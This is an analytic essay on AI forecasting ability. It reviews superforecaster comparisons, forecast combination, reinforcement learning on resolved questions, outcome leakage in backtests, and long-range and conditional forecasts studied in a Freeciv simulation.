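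Good Judgment's main example is the Financial Times test on Federal Reserve decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market. Good Judgment says the test was a backtest starting in November 2024 that compared the AI, the market and superforecasters, with controls to keep the outcomes from the AI. Good Judgment's *Alternative data* cites an analysis by the Financial Times journalist Joel Suss, who found superforecasters 30% more accurate on average than futures markets in 2024 and 2025. According to Good Judgment's *Monetary Policy Radar*, Suss found that they also beat the market in 2023.

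The comparison with superforecasters is reasonable, because it shows that people could improve on the market where the AI didn't. But the Fed makes only eight scheduled rate decisions a year, so a test that began in November 2024 covers about 14 decisions by mid-2026. Most were also easy to predict by the time they came. Fortune's *Kalshi maintains a ‘perfect forecast record’ in predicting Fed rate decisions* (2026) is about a prediction market where people bet on these decisions. If the market's favourite always wins, a forecaster can beat the market only by being more confident in the favourite or by becoming confident sooner, and a 30% improvement on a very small error is also very small.

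Beating the market would not prove that a system has judgment either, because one that reads an official document an hour before other traders will beat the price through speed alone.

### Weak forecasts that improve strong ones

Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, study when a weaker forecast can improve a stronger one. Suppose the market says 70% and a model says 55%. A combined forecast moves part of the way from the market towards the model:

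combined forecast = market + λ × (model − market)

With a weight λ of 0.2, the result is 67%. The best weight depends on whether the model's disagreements line up with the market's errors. If d is the model's forecast minus the market's, and e is the market's forecast minus the outcome (1 or 0), then

best λ = −(average of d × e) / (average of d²)

If the model tends to be below the market when the market is too high and above it when the market is too low, then d × e is negative on average and the best weight on the model is above zero. This can happen even if the model makes larger errors than the market overall. If the model's differences from the market are unrelated to the market's errors, the best weight is zero.

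Tiwari and colleagues tested whether four small or older open models could improve existing forecasts from markets, crowds and statistical models on 4,974 resolved questions. The models had no search tools and didn't see the existing forecasts. The best model alone had a Brier score about 25% worse than those forecasts. Combining the existing forecasts with those of all four models, using weights learned from earlier questions, improved the score by 3.35% (95% interval 1.8% to 4.9%). On a separate set of 1,173 later questions, the improvement was similar in size but not statistically significant.

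The models helped least where many people had already forecast. They got a weight of about 0.20 in the quarter of market and crowd questions with the fewest participants, and about 0.03 in the quarter with the most. With those weights, a market at 70% would move to 67% in the first case and 69.6% in the second. On Polymarket, one of the largest prediction markets, the improvement was close to zero.

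The models also added only about half as much when they were given the other forecast first. This may partly explain why the Vaticinus preprint found that models added almost nothing to the market price on ForecastBench, where the prompt includes the price. The AIA Forecaster, which is stronger than these models, did add something on busy markets. The best combination gave it a weight of about one-third and scored 0.106, compared with 0.111 for the market alone. Alur and colleagues put the weight between 0.12 and 0.47, but that range is probably too narrow because their 1,610 forecasts cover only 322 questions.

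These results count against the strongest form of Good Judgment's objection, since a model that only repeated the price could not improve it. But they don't show that the improvement came from judgment, because the models may have used base rates that small groups of forecasters had neglected.

### Trading profits

Traders make money on a prediction market by finding wrong prices, so profits seem to be the best evidence that AI systems can find them. The most famous case is Theo Summer, a co-founder of Preseen. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that he used AI tools to turn $35 into $1.9 million on Kalshi in seven months. The Hindustan Times calls this the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history and reports that the forecasting company FutureSearch had made 6% since June on a $100,000 Kalshi portfolio. A founder told Scott Alexander of Astral Codex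 Ten that his company was beating the stock market by 25%. Alexander believes these claims, though he says the stock market result could be luck.

Companies that sell forecasts have good reason to publicise their profits, while traders whose bots lost money mostly keep quiet, which creates survivorship bias. Someone with no skill who bets at fair prices has at most about a 1 in 55,000 chance of turning $35 into $1.94 million, whatever strategy they use. If a million people tried, about 18 could succeed by luck. Far fewer people probably try anything so extreme, so luck isn't the most likely explanation for Summer's result. A record of his individual bets would remove much of the doubt, because a steady profit over thousands of small bets is much harder to get by chance than a few large wins.

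Even a skilled trader's profits may come mostly from speed. Alexander notes that a person might need hours to find a wrong price and can then bet only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects, while an AI can do this on hundreds of markets a week. Summer told Alexander he couldn't repeat the feat because his AI had already taken the limited easy money on Kalshi. That suggests the AI had been finding wrong prices in neglected markets, which takes less judgment than improving on the price in a busy one. Preseen's bot was in 40th place in the summer Metaculus Cup when Alexander wrote about it. It had recently beaten all the human entrants in a Metaculus contest about finance, where Alexander thinks AI systems may have a special advantage because so much data is available.

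### How much judgment ordinary questions demand

The fourth premise is only partly true of ordinary tournament questions. Many of them require judgment from a person with a few hours to work, but less from a system that can read hundreds of pages and repeat its forecast ten times. The final score combines research and judgment, so a bot that matches the Pros may be better than they are at research and worse at weighing what it finds.

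The systems may still exercise judgment, because after the searches a model has to turn conflicting reports into a number. Averaging ten forecasts can't correct a misreading of the evidence that all ten share, and the formula makes a forecast worse if it is on the wrong side of 50%. Nobody has measured how much of the systems' accuracy depends on how the model weighs the reports.

A better test would give people and models the same file of evidence, with no market price and no further searches, on questions where the evidence conflicts. Alur and colleagues mention a benchmark, Prophet Arena, that partly does this by fixing which news sources models can use. They criticise it for making forecasting too easy by removing the search for information, but removing the search is an advantage for measuring judgment.

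## Past events as training data for forecasting

The first premise of the argument from forecasting is that live questions have no checkable answer in training. That is true, but trainers can use questions about past events instead. If a model's training text ends in early 2024, it has no more information about that November's US presidential election than people had at that point. Its trainers know who won, so they can ask it for a forecast and score the answer immediately. Several groups have trained models on past events in this way. It is much harder to find out whether the makers of general-purpose models do the same. The third premise, that the models improved without checked answers of the same kind, depends on whether they do.

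### From a resolved question to a reward

Researchers choose a date before the outcome was known, give the model only what people had published by then, score its forecast and adjust the model's weights. Suppose a researcher uses the question about Kevin McCarthy, with 25 September 2023 as the date. The model makes four attempts and forecasts 10%, 20%, 40% and 60%. The question resolved as No, so the Brier scores are 0.01, 0.04, 0.16 and 0.36. The rewards are these scores with a minus sign in front. Subtracting the average reward, about −0.14, from each gives +0.13, +0.10, −0.02 and −0.22. Training then makes the reasoning behind the two lowest forecasts more likely and the reasoning behind the 60% forecast less likely.

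A training program can score a model's forecasts on past questions within seconds, whereas a volunteer in the Good Judgment Project might wait months to learn whether a forecast was any good. The model can also attempt the same question several times with no memory of its earlier attempts, which no person can do. Past questions therefore meet all three of Karpathy's conditions for this kind of training.

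Researchers can also train a model on live questions. Nobody knows the outcomes when the model forecasts, so they can't leak. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that collects questions every evening with answers due the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will be 84 or 85°F. The program stores the model's attempts, looks up the outcomes the following evening and then updates the model. Over five days, it dropped about 36% of the questions because it couldn't find their outcomes in time.

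### The main experiments

The experiments differ mostly in where the questions come from and how the model gets its news. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) started with resolved questions from Polymarket and put news headlines in the prompt. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) generated questions automatically from news articles and used a separate model to look up the outcomes in later news. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) also made questions from the news, but the answers were mostly names and places instead of Yes or No. In *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, published by Thinking Machines in March 2026, the forecasting company Mantic used news that its research system had collected for each question beforehand.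 *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) let the model run its own searches during training, so that the reward could improve its searching too.

| Experiment | Weights in the model | Training questions | Reward | Change with training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues, 2025 | 14 billion | 10,000 from Polymarket, 100,000 generated | Brier score | Brier score from 0.215 to 0.190 |
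| Turtel and colleagues, 2026 | 32 billion | 5,120 generated | Logarithmic score | Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179 |
| Chandak and colleagues (trial run) | 8 billion | 20,000 generated | Accuracy plus a form of Brier score | Correct answers from 19.3% to 22.4% |
| Thinking Machines | 120 billion | About 10,000 generated | Brier score | Metaculus baseline score from 38.6 to 45.8 |
| Afifi and colleagues | 35 billion | 2,113 from Polymarket | Brier score | Calibration error from 0.185 to 0.128 |
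| Han and colleagues | 3, 4 and 8 billion | Up to 500 live questions a day for eight days | Brier score | Accuracy, Brier score and calibration improved |

The rows use different test questions, so only the change within each row means much. The Metaculus baseline scale gives 0 for answering 50% every time and 100 for perfect foresight. Chandak and colleagues trained their final model on about 52,000 generated questions and 2,000 yes/no questions from Metaculus. On 302 later questions, it scored better than an open OpenAI model about fifteen times its size.

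Training usually made a small model forecast about as well as much larger general-purpose ones. The 2025 model from Turtel and colleagues scored better than OpenAI's o1, which scored 0.202, although the 2025 model's score came from the median of seven forecasts. A version trained only on the 10,000 Polymarket questions scored 0.199. Their 2026 model beat a model from the same family with seven times as many weights, which scored 0.211. Mantic's model scored slightly better than Google's Gemini 3 Pro. But the 2025 model did much worse than the market price, which scored 0.151 on the same questions.

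Afifi and colleagues claim that their model outperformed every leading model they tested, scoring 0.254 compared with 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5 (lower is better). All of these models, including theirs, did slightly worse than the 0.25 that comes from always answering 50%. The questions were hard because the researchers kept only those with a market price between 10% and 90% and hid the price from the models. Hiding the price worsened the leading models' scores by 0.055 to 0.075, several times the effect of any training in the study.

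Lightning Rod Labs (2026), the company behind both of the Turtel experiments, reports that its small forecasting model Foresight-v3 ranked fourth on ForecastBench in July 2026, with a Brier Index of 67.7 compared with 69.3 for the superforecasters. The result is self-reported, and the company says that positions on the leaderboard change daily. But ForecastBench scores forecasts of questions that are unresolved when the forecasts are made, so leaked outcomes can't explain the result. If the company trained this model by its published method, at least one system near the top of the leaderboard learned from forecasts checked against outcomes.

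### What the models learn

Some of the improvement is only better calibration. In the 2026 experiment by Turtel and colleagues, the average calibration error on Metaculus questions fell from 0.22 to 0.10. Squaring these numbers gives a rough estimate of how much miscalibration added to the Brier score, about 0.047 before training and 0.011 after. By that estimate, better calibration accounts for a little over half of the 0.068 total improvement. In the 2025 experiment, the model was fairly well calibrated from the start, and by the same calculation, calibration accounts for only about 0.004 of the 0.025 improvement. Both models apparently also became better at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't.

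Of these groups, only Chandak and colleagues report gains outside forecasting. After training on news events, their model was better calibrated on short factual questions, graduate-level science questions and a broad set of exam questions, all of which already had known answers. The gain was in how well the model's confidence matched its accuracy, rather than in its knowledge or reasoning.

They also tested whether the model's forecasts for events up to 2028 were consistent with each other, for example whether its probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to 100%. The main text reports improvements of 44% and 19% on two measures of consistency, but the appendix gives 15% and 4%. The trained model did clearly worse than before on the check of an event against its opposite.

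Training on one form of question didn't reliably help with another. In trial runs by Chandak and colleagues, training on 20,000 yes/no questions barely changed the model's score on open-ended questions, and training on 20,000 open-ended questions didn't improve its forecasts on yes/no questions from Metaculus. Han and colleagues, by contrast, trained three models on yes/no questions, and all three also improved on a set that included multiple-choice and numeric questions. Those models ran their own searches during training, so they may have learned to search better, which helps with any form of question. The searches could also reach prediction markets, so the models may partly have learned to look up market prices.

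### Rewards from single outcomes

A forecast based on bad reasoning can still earn a high reward. Afifi and colleagues print the record of their trained model forecasting whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by 30 June 2026, with a cutoff of 11 June. The leak filter blocked two pages that the model tried to read. The model searched for Trump's positions in the 2024 campaign and listed what he might do if elected in 2024 as an open question. It then forecast 20%, and the question resolved as No, giving a very good Brier score of 0.04. This forecast was part of a test, but in training it would have earned a high reward. If the other attempts on the question had given higher probabilities, the update would have made this outdated reasoning more likely.

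Over thousands of questions such luck should average out, but a common version of the training method prevents this. Suppose an event has a 90% chance, and the model forecasts 90% in one attempt and 99% in another. If the event happens, the 99% forecast has the better Brier score by about 0.01. If it doesn't, the 99% forecast is worse by 0.17. The rare large loss outweighs the frequent small gains, so the 90% forecast earns the higher reward on average, as it should. But the common version rescales the rewards on each question to the same spread, which makes the small gain count as much as the large loss. Because the 99% forecast scores better nine times in ten, the model then drifts towards certainty.

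This happened to Turtel and colleagues in 2025. With the rescaling, 39% of their model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0% or 100%. The model gave a 0% chance that Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times during a press appearance. Without the rescaling, only 8% of forecasts were that extreme, but some answers turned into gibberish or switched between English and Chinese mid-sentence. The researchers had to deduct points for nonsense to keep the training stable.

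Chandak and colleagues chose open-ended questions partly to reduce the role of luck. A model with bad reasoning gets a yes/no question right about half the time, but it will rarely name Ukraine's next prime minister by accident. However, correct answers also become rare. Their version of the Brier score is zero for an answer given with zero confidence, and a guess with a 10% chance of being right, given with 10% confidence, scores only 0.01 on average. When they used this score alone as the reward, the model answered "Unknown" to about 40% of questions. Adding a full point for every correct answer reduced that to about 4%.

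### Many questions about the same events

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) warns that questions from the same period are connected. A model that has just learned who won an election can use that to answer a question about the earlier primaries. Putting the questions in date order prevents this, but it doesn't reproduce the task of forecasting far ahead. A model also learns less from connected questions than from the same number of independent ones, because hundreds of questions about the consequences of one election can all reward the same lucky guess about who would win it.

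Experiments have given different results on how much this matters. In 2025, Turtel and colleagues showed their model each question once, in date order, because repeated passes led it to memorise outcomes. Chandak and colleagues trained their model on each question five times and found no notable difference between date order and random order, and its forecasts of later events still improved. Each of their questions came from a different news article, and most had many possible answers, so memorised outcomes may have been less useful.

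A model can also appear to have become better at forecasting when it has only learned what happened. In their 2026 experiment, Turtel and colleagues trained a model on forecasts from July 2024 to January 2025 and tested it on later ones. If the model learned from its rewards who had won the US election, it would do better on questions about 2025 even if its judgment hadn't improved. The effect may be small, because news in the prompts would have revealed much of this information.

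*LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025) describes an earlier experiment with Polymarket questions. As a useful control, the researchers trained some copies of the model with randomised outcomes, to measure how much of the benefit came from learning from outcomes rather than from seeing more information. But real outcomes teach a model both how to forecast and what has happened recently, and this control can't separate the two.

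The supply of suitable events is also limited, because an event has to come after the model's training cutoff or the model may remember it. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) lists Claude Opus 5.5 with a training cutoff in June 2026 and a release in September, which leaves about three months of events at release. A question that took two years to resolve is suitable only for a model whose training text ended more than two years ago. The method therefore speeds up feedback on slow questions only for older models or models deliberately trained on older text.

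### Leakage

Leaked outcomes can teach a model bad habits in training and then inflate its score in a backtest. Outcomes can leak through the choice of questions. Paleka and colleagues imagine a backtest in 2025 that asks, as of 2021, whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A model that knows the date of the test can tell that the answer is No, because a Yes couldn't be settled until 2026, when she would have turned 100. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in Halawi and colleagues' dataset concerned events that had resolved early, so a model could work out the answer without forecasting.

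Questions written from news articles have a similar problem, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One dataset included a question about whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Even very simple programs could answer more than 80% of that dataset's yes/no questions correctly.

Searches limited to older pages can also reveal later information. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020 and got prominent results about US politics, although the date became politically important only in 2021. The search engine had apparently ranked the old pages using later data. Another page was dated January 2024 but mentioned a Nobel Prize announced that October.

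Stated training cutoffs aren't fully reliable either. OpenAI gave October 2023 as the cutoff for GPT-4o, but when researchers told the model its cutoff was November, it correctly dated a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping to 15 November. It may have guessed, since the press was already discussing a visit in October.

Chandak and colleagues found that more than 40% of the questions they selected leaked the answer in their own text. Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made a model worse at forecasting, perhaps because it learned to look for the answer in the question. Training helped once the researchers removed the leaks, and 10,000 fully filtered questions worked better than 30,000 with only the leaks removed. *Curating the Future*, a later version of the same work, also reports that training on the uncurated questions lowers performance.

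Careful backtests can keep leakage small. Wang and colleagues asked eight models 287 questions as of 1 July 2026. The models could search an archive of about 20 million news pages saved before that date, which can't contain later news, and the live web. Another model screened each web page without seeing the question or its answer, and withheld 16% of them. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, had a Brier Index of 54.3 without searching and 58.4 with both sources. Across the eight models, the archive alone provided about four-fifths of the gain from using both, so leaks from the web can explain only a small part of the improvement.

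Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the writers of some of the benchmark's questions could see the outcomes. In an earlier run with 232 written questions, posed as of 1 March 2026, searching made little difference, and searching the archive lowered one DeepSeek model's score from 54.1 to 52.6. But the models could make only 20 tool calls per question in that run, compared with 100 in the later one. The program that finds events and writes questions can work for any past date its news archive covers, and Wang and colleagues suggest using it to produce training questions as well as tests.

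### Whether general-purpose models learned this way

The third premise is false for specialised models trained on resolved questions. But the argument from forecasting is mainly about general-purpose models, and companies seldom publish what they train those on. According to Wang and colleagues, the makers of the five open models they tested don't state when the training text ends. In the Thinking Machines post, Mantic writes that the standard models behind the most successful forecasting systems were not, to its knowledge, explicitly trained for forecasting. Mantic knows these models well as a customer, but it can't see how they were made.

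Some indirect evidence suggests that forecasting skill transfers from other kinds of training. Mantic's training on 10,000 resolved questions improved OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b by seven points, which probably would not have happened if OpenAI had already trained it on a large number of such questions. In the 2025 experiment by Turtel and colleagues, o1 forecast better than a small model that had not been trained on forecasting, but its calibration error was about the same, at 0.093, and well above the 0.062 of the trained version. It therefore showed no sign of the good calibration that forecasting rewards produce. In Metaculus's tests with a fixed prompt, every model run in two versions forecast better with more reasoning time, and companies train models to reason largely on mathematics and programming.

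The skill that transfers may be research rather than judgment. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, models that read more pages gained more from searching, with a correlation of 0.83, while accuracy without searching was only weakly related to the gain. Claude Opus 5.5 was the most accurate model without searching, but it read less than one page per question and gained only 2.4 points. Kimi K3, an open Chinese model, started 3.6 points behind it and nearly caught up by reading much more. Companies can use questions with known answers to train models to find information, so this explanation fits the claim that models improve most where a program can check their work.

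Training a model directly on forecasting questions would be cheap and hard to detect. Chandak and colleagues spent about $2,200 generating their training questions and used roughly 1,000 hours of processor time on the final run, which is trivial for a large AI company. They published their questions and code, and so did Afifi and colleagues. A company could add such questions to a much larger collection of training tasks without deciding to specialise in forecasting, and might not think the addition worth announcing. Models may also have learned from forecasting sites by imitation, since years of questions, forecasts and arguments from those sites could easily be in the training text, as Paleka and colleagues point out.

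Companies could settle this most simply by saying whether they trained on resolved questions, how many they used and which model they started with. Without that information, researchers could train copies of one open model, some on mathematics and programming alone, some on resolved questions and some on both, and compare their forecasts on live questions. If the copies trained only on mathematics and programming improved nearly as much as the others, that would be strong evidence for transfer. The experiments above can't settle this because they mostly compare a model trained on forecasting with the same model before training.

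Outsiders can also look for traces of direct training in finished models. Chandak and colleagues' trial runs suggest that a model trained on yes/no questions would do noticeably better on them than on open-ended questions about the same events. Unusually good calibration might be another trace. In tests by Wang and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were within one point of each other in accuracy, but Astra's calibration error was 0.058 and Opus's was 0.110. Direct training on forecasts could explain this gap in calibration, but so could other differences in training, and the estimates are based on only 287 questions.

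Transfer probably explains much of the improvement up to about 2025, when both o1 and gpt-oss-120b still appeared to have had little training in forecasting. Nobody outside the companies can tell how much it explains for the newest models.

### Two readings of the same results

Past questions have definite answers, a program can score any number of them, and training on them works, so forecasting could be considered a checkable domain. Wei's "verifier's law" would then predict that models become good at forecasting, and their success would be no evidence against it. This is a strong objection to the usual argument from forecasting, which treats the lack of an answer at the time of the forecast as a lack of feedback in training. But checkable answers provide that feedback only if somebody trains a model on them. If general-purpose models reached their present level without training on resolved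 questions, they still acquired the skill without direct rewards for it.

The same results also suggest that the claim that models will stay weak at tasks with slow feedback covers fewer tasks than many people assume. Turtel and colleagues mention elections and court decisions, which take months or years, as events whose outcomes could serve as rewards. The method could in principle work wherever people have kept dated records of what they knew and what happened next, such as in drug trials or lending. Anyone making the claim would then have to check, for each task, whether such records exist and contain enough separate cases. Karpathy, who thinks almost everything can be made checkable to some extent, might well agree. The method still needs an outcome, so it can't directly help with questions that never get one.

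Both readings can be correct, because one is about whether forecasting is a counterexample and the other is about how widely the claim applies. Neither shows that faster feedback will help forecasting as much as it helped mathematics, where models trained this way improved very quickly. In forecasting, it has so far mostly raised small models to the level of general-purpose ones. Noisy rewards, a shortage of independent events or the small size of most of the models may explain the small gains. Narayanan and Kapoor would add that there may not be much left to learn.

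## Questions that resolve late, partly or never

Training on past events works only if the events have known outcomes. Many of the questions people care about most resolve decades later, resolve only for the option they choose, or never resolve. AI systems probably match superforecasters on ordinary questions, but they may do much worse on these, and having fewer outcomes to score makes it harder to tell whether they do.

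### Long-range questions

ForecastBench collects forecasts up to ten years ahead, but the first results from Karger and colleagues covered only those for 7 to 180 days ahead. The three-year forecasts from the first round, in July 2024, come due in July 2027 and will directly compare superforecasters only with the models of 2024. There is therefore no direct test yet of whether humans still lead at long range.

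The best long-range evidence is about people. A 2023 study by Philip Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about the spread of nuclear weapons and changes to national borders over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Astral Codex Ten calls it the "lone bright spot" in a field where scientists don't want to wait decades for results. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy also fell faster on subjects where expertise had given no advantage at shorter range, so short-range results were some guide to long-range ones. But the researchers had chosen things that rarely change, which are easier to forecast, and the results may not hold for language models.

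Astral Codex Ten's ideal experiment would ask an AI with no knowledge of modern events to forecast them. Researchers could score the answers immediately. However, a model trained only on text written before, say, 1975 would have far less training data than today's models, and might forecast worse for that reason alone.

### Distant outcomes in a simulated world

A simulation can also provide distant outcomes immediately. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, a strategy game in which rival civilisations found cities, develop technology and fight. Computer players play to turn 60. A language model then reads a report on the state of the game and forecasts what will be true at seven later points, from turn 90 to turn 270.

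Nine models answered 4,655 yes/no questions about 11 games. Their Brier scores averaged 0.205 for turn 90, 0.287 for turn 210 and 0.264 for turn 270 (lower is better). Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable, because more can happen in 210 turns than in 30. But the uncertainty of an event with probability p adds p(1 − p) to the expected score, which is at most 0.25, so the models' errors must account for at least 0.037 of the score for turn 210. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, better than the models' averages for turns 210 and 270. These numbers are rough, since the outcomes of many questions about the same game are linked. The models made almost no mistakes on questions about the current turn, so misreading the report doesn't explain the errors.

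Lee and colleagues also compared the ranking of 30 models in the game with their ranking on ForecastBench's dataset questions. The correlation was 0.63 for turn 90, 0.17 for turn 210 and 0.48 for turn 270. A model's record on real questions was therefore a decent guide to its short-range forecasts in the game but less reliable for longer-range ones.

### When fast growth stops

Under some conditions, more capable models forecast better at short range but worse at long range. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, asked models for a range of values instead of a single probability. For a civilisation's treasury, for example, a model gave five amounts, including those it thought the true amount had a 10% and a 90% chance of falling below. Models that scored higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, tended to give better ranges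 for turn 90 (a correlation of 0.67) and worse ones for turn 270 (−0.42, with a 95% interval from −0.72 to −0.02).

Most of the problem came from the highest of the five values. Suppose weekly measles cases have been doubling but then fall back to 100, and one model's 90% value was 1,000 while another's was 10,000. The usual penalty for a 90% value that turns out too high is a tenth of the difference, so the first model loses 90 points and the second loses 990. A yes/no question about whether there would be more than 500 cases could easily hide this gap. The two models might have answered 55% and 60%, for Brier scores of 0.30 and 0.36. The more capable models did score better on the yes/no questions about Freeciv.

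Merrill and colleagues used artificial data to find the cause. In 50 simulated epidemics, infections grew faster and faster until a public health measure reduced them, and more capable models did worse (−0.62). When the researchers replaced the accelerating growth with steady growth followed by a similar drop, more capable models did better (0.61). The models apparently recognised the accelerating trend and extended it too far.

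The same thing happened with real data on COVID-19, hyperinflation and US house prices from before the crash. But the researchers chose these cases because the growth stopped, which penalises even a reasonable forecast that it might continue. Their measles data are more convincing because they include all 1,339 usable seasons across every state from 1928 to 1962. More capable models did better two weeks ahead (0.64) but worse 20 weeks ahead (−0.41).

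In most of these tests, the models saw only unlabelled numbers. When the researchers named the country and the start date for the COVID-19 data, more capable models did better again. Naming the subject made no difference for hyperinflation, although models correctly identified the crisis in 46 of 48 cases when asked. While forecasting Brazilian prices in the 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform might stabilise them, but it still followed the trend, and its middle estimate was about seven million times too high. More research wouldn't have helped much, because the model already had the relevant fact and gave it almost no weight.

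The models had no search tools, and in the tests outside Freeciv they had very little reasoning time. A scaffold that looked up how past epidemics ended might avoid the worst errors. But more reasoning time may not be enough, because in Freeciv the pattern was stronger among models that used their normal reasoning (−0.56).

### Conditional forecasts

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another happens, such as the chance of a stock market crash if the Democrats win the next US election. If they lose, nobody can score the forecast. When each condition has a 20% chance of coming true, a test therefore needs five times as many questions. The earlier example needed about 340 ordinary questions to tell forecasts of 70% and 80% apart, and would need about 1,700 conditional ones.

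Astral Codex Ten reports that, about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute tested models on conditional questions and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The models didn't seem to fully understand what a conditional was. Astral Codex Ten doesn't describe the test's design or give scores. The experts it interviewed expected gradual improvement. They thought AI systems were still worse than top superforecasters, but wouldn't guess how they compared with an average smart person. The experts are preparing a new benchmark that should give a better measure.

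The closest published results are from the questions about pairs of events in ForecastBench's first round. A model had to give a probability for each of the four combinations, such as a recession with a record stock market and a recession without one. These answers contain a conditional forecast, because

P(B given A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

If a model gives a 25% chance of a recession and a 5% chance of a recession with a record stock market, those forecasts imply a 20% chance of a record stock market if a recession comes.

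People never answered the paired questions, so Karger and colleagues estimated their scores by treating the events in each pair as unrelated, which probably understates how well people would do. Even so, with the pairs included, the public's estimated score was 0.096, much better than the 0.130 of the best model, GPT-4o (lower is better). On single questions, the public and the best model scored almost the same, so the pairs seem to have caused the models' extra difficulty. GPT-4o would probably have done better by multiplying its forecasts for the separate events. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may not have the same problem.

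Explicit instructions about conditional reasoning may not improve forecasts. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) reports that a superforecaster's prompt that used conditional odds ratios worsened models' Brier scores by about 0.023. It was the only prompt whose effect stayed statistically significant after adjustment. The models may be poor at conditional reasoning, or the prompt may just have been badly designed.

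### When the conditional answer misleads

Even a perfect conditional forecast can be a bad guide to what to do. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of someone who wants to know in 2025 whether a Democratic victory in 2026 would harm the economy. A bad economy might help the Democrats win and then continue into 2027. Suppose the election result has no effect on the economy, and the chances are as follows.

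| Economy in 2026 | Chance | Democrats win | Bad economy in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 50% | 80% | 70% |
| Strong | 50% | 40% | 20% |

In 100 such elections, the Democrats win 60, 40 in a weak economy and 20 in a strong one. A bad economy follows 28 of the weak-economy wins and 4 of the strong-economy wins, or 32 of the 60. The conditional forecast is therefore 53% if the Democrats win and, by the same method, about 33% if they lose. If a coin toss decided the election instead, the chance of a bad economy would be 45% whoever won. The correct conditional forecasts therefore differ by about 20 points even though the winner has no causal effect on the economy.

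Statisticians write the causal version as P(Y given do(X)), where "do" means that someone brings X about, whatever the circumstances. A forecaster can get closer to it by adding conditions to the question. If the question also specifies that the economy was weak in 2026, the answer is 70% for either election result, and the false effect disappears. Ten yes/no conditions have 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a team of people to forecast but only a moderate expense for an AI. Astral Codex Ten reports that at least one company does something like this, but that nobody has studied how well it works. The method can fail if the forecaster leaves out a condition that affects both the election and the economy.

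### Replaying a game with one change

Unlike a real election, a Freeciv game can continue from the same saved turn in two different ways. Lee and colleagues copied saved games, changed one thing and let the games continue. In one pilot, they switched a civilisation's government to a republic, and in another they added 500 gold to its treasury. They compared each model's original forecast with one it made after learning of the change, and scored both against the changed game.

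All nine models did better when told about the change, by 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold. Some of the improvement may be arithmetic, since a treasury with 500 extra gold is more likely to pass a given threshold. In a separate test, Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't one of the nine, had a Brier score of 0.169 with no condition, 0.165 with a meaningless condition and 0.360 with the switch to a republic. Lee and colleagues conclude that it responded to the content of the condition and not just to the word "if". But the response evidently didn't help, since always answering 50% would have scored much better than 0.360.

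As a next step, Lee and colleagues propose replaying the same turn many times with different random events. If a city fell in 300 of 1,000 replays, researchers could score a forecast against 30% instead of against one lucky or unlucky outcome. This would remove most of the noise that makes so many questions necessary in real forecasting tests.

It isn't clear how far these findings apply outside the game. Astral Codex Ten argues that the real world is harder to forecast, but that the gaps between ordinary, conditional and causal forecasts may be similar to those in the game. Comparing the models with human forecasters in the game would help, but the only such comparison so far had ten participants and 24 questions. The participants' combined forecast was no better than assigning equal probability to every outcome.

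### Forecasts of AI progress

Forecasts of AI progress resolve sooner than many long-range questions, but people and AI forecasters have often underestimated that progress. The Longterm Wiki summarises results from a Forecasting Research Institute tournament on future risks. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the AI developments that later happened, while subject experts had given 24.6%.

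These figures alone don't prove that either group underestimated the pace of progress. If a question has ten possible answers and each has a 10% chance, a perfect forecaster also gives 10% to the one that happens. The answer depends on whether the forecasters put most of their remaining probability on slower progress. The figures do show that the experts gave what happened a higher probability than the superforecasters did, which is unusual because superforecasters tend to do well against experts.

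Forecasters have also underestimated how quickly AI would improve at forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute announced probable parity only nine months after Bastani and colleagues had quoted Nate Silver's estimate of 10 to 15 years. Bastani and colleagues had themselves projected November 2026, which was much closer but still a few months too late. According to Astral Codex Ten, top human and AI forecasters also underestimated AI in summer 2026, when they gave only a 5% chance that it would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, during the year.

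Some experts think there may be no special problem. Progress in one area of AI usually comes with progress in others, so when good forecasters are wrong about one AI question, they will tend to be wrong about many. Suppose forecasters give 5% to each of 20 milestones, and five happen. If the milestones were independent, the chance of five or more would be about 0.3%, and the forecasts would look very poor. But suppose there was a 10% chance of fast progress across AI, which would give each milestone a 41% chance, and that otherwise each had a 1% chance. Each milestone would still have a 5% chance overall, but the chance of five or more would be almost 10%. On this view, forecasters had one piece of bad luck between 2022 and 2026, and their results should return to normal.

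Others think the usual forecasting method fails for AI. Good forecasters normally start from base rates and adjust a little for present circumstances, while people who reason from big ideas normally do worse. But one big idea about AI may have been right, namely that models keep improving predictably as companies train them with more computing power and data.

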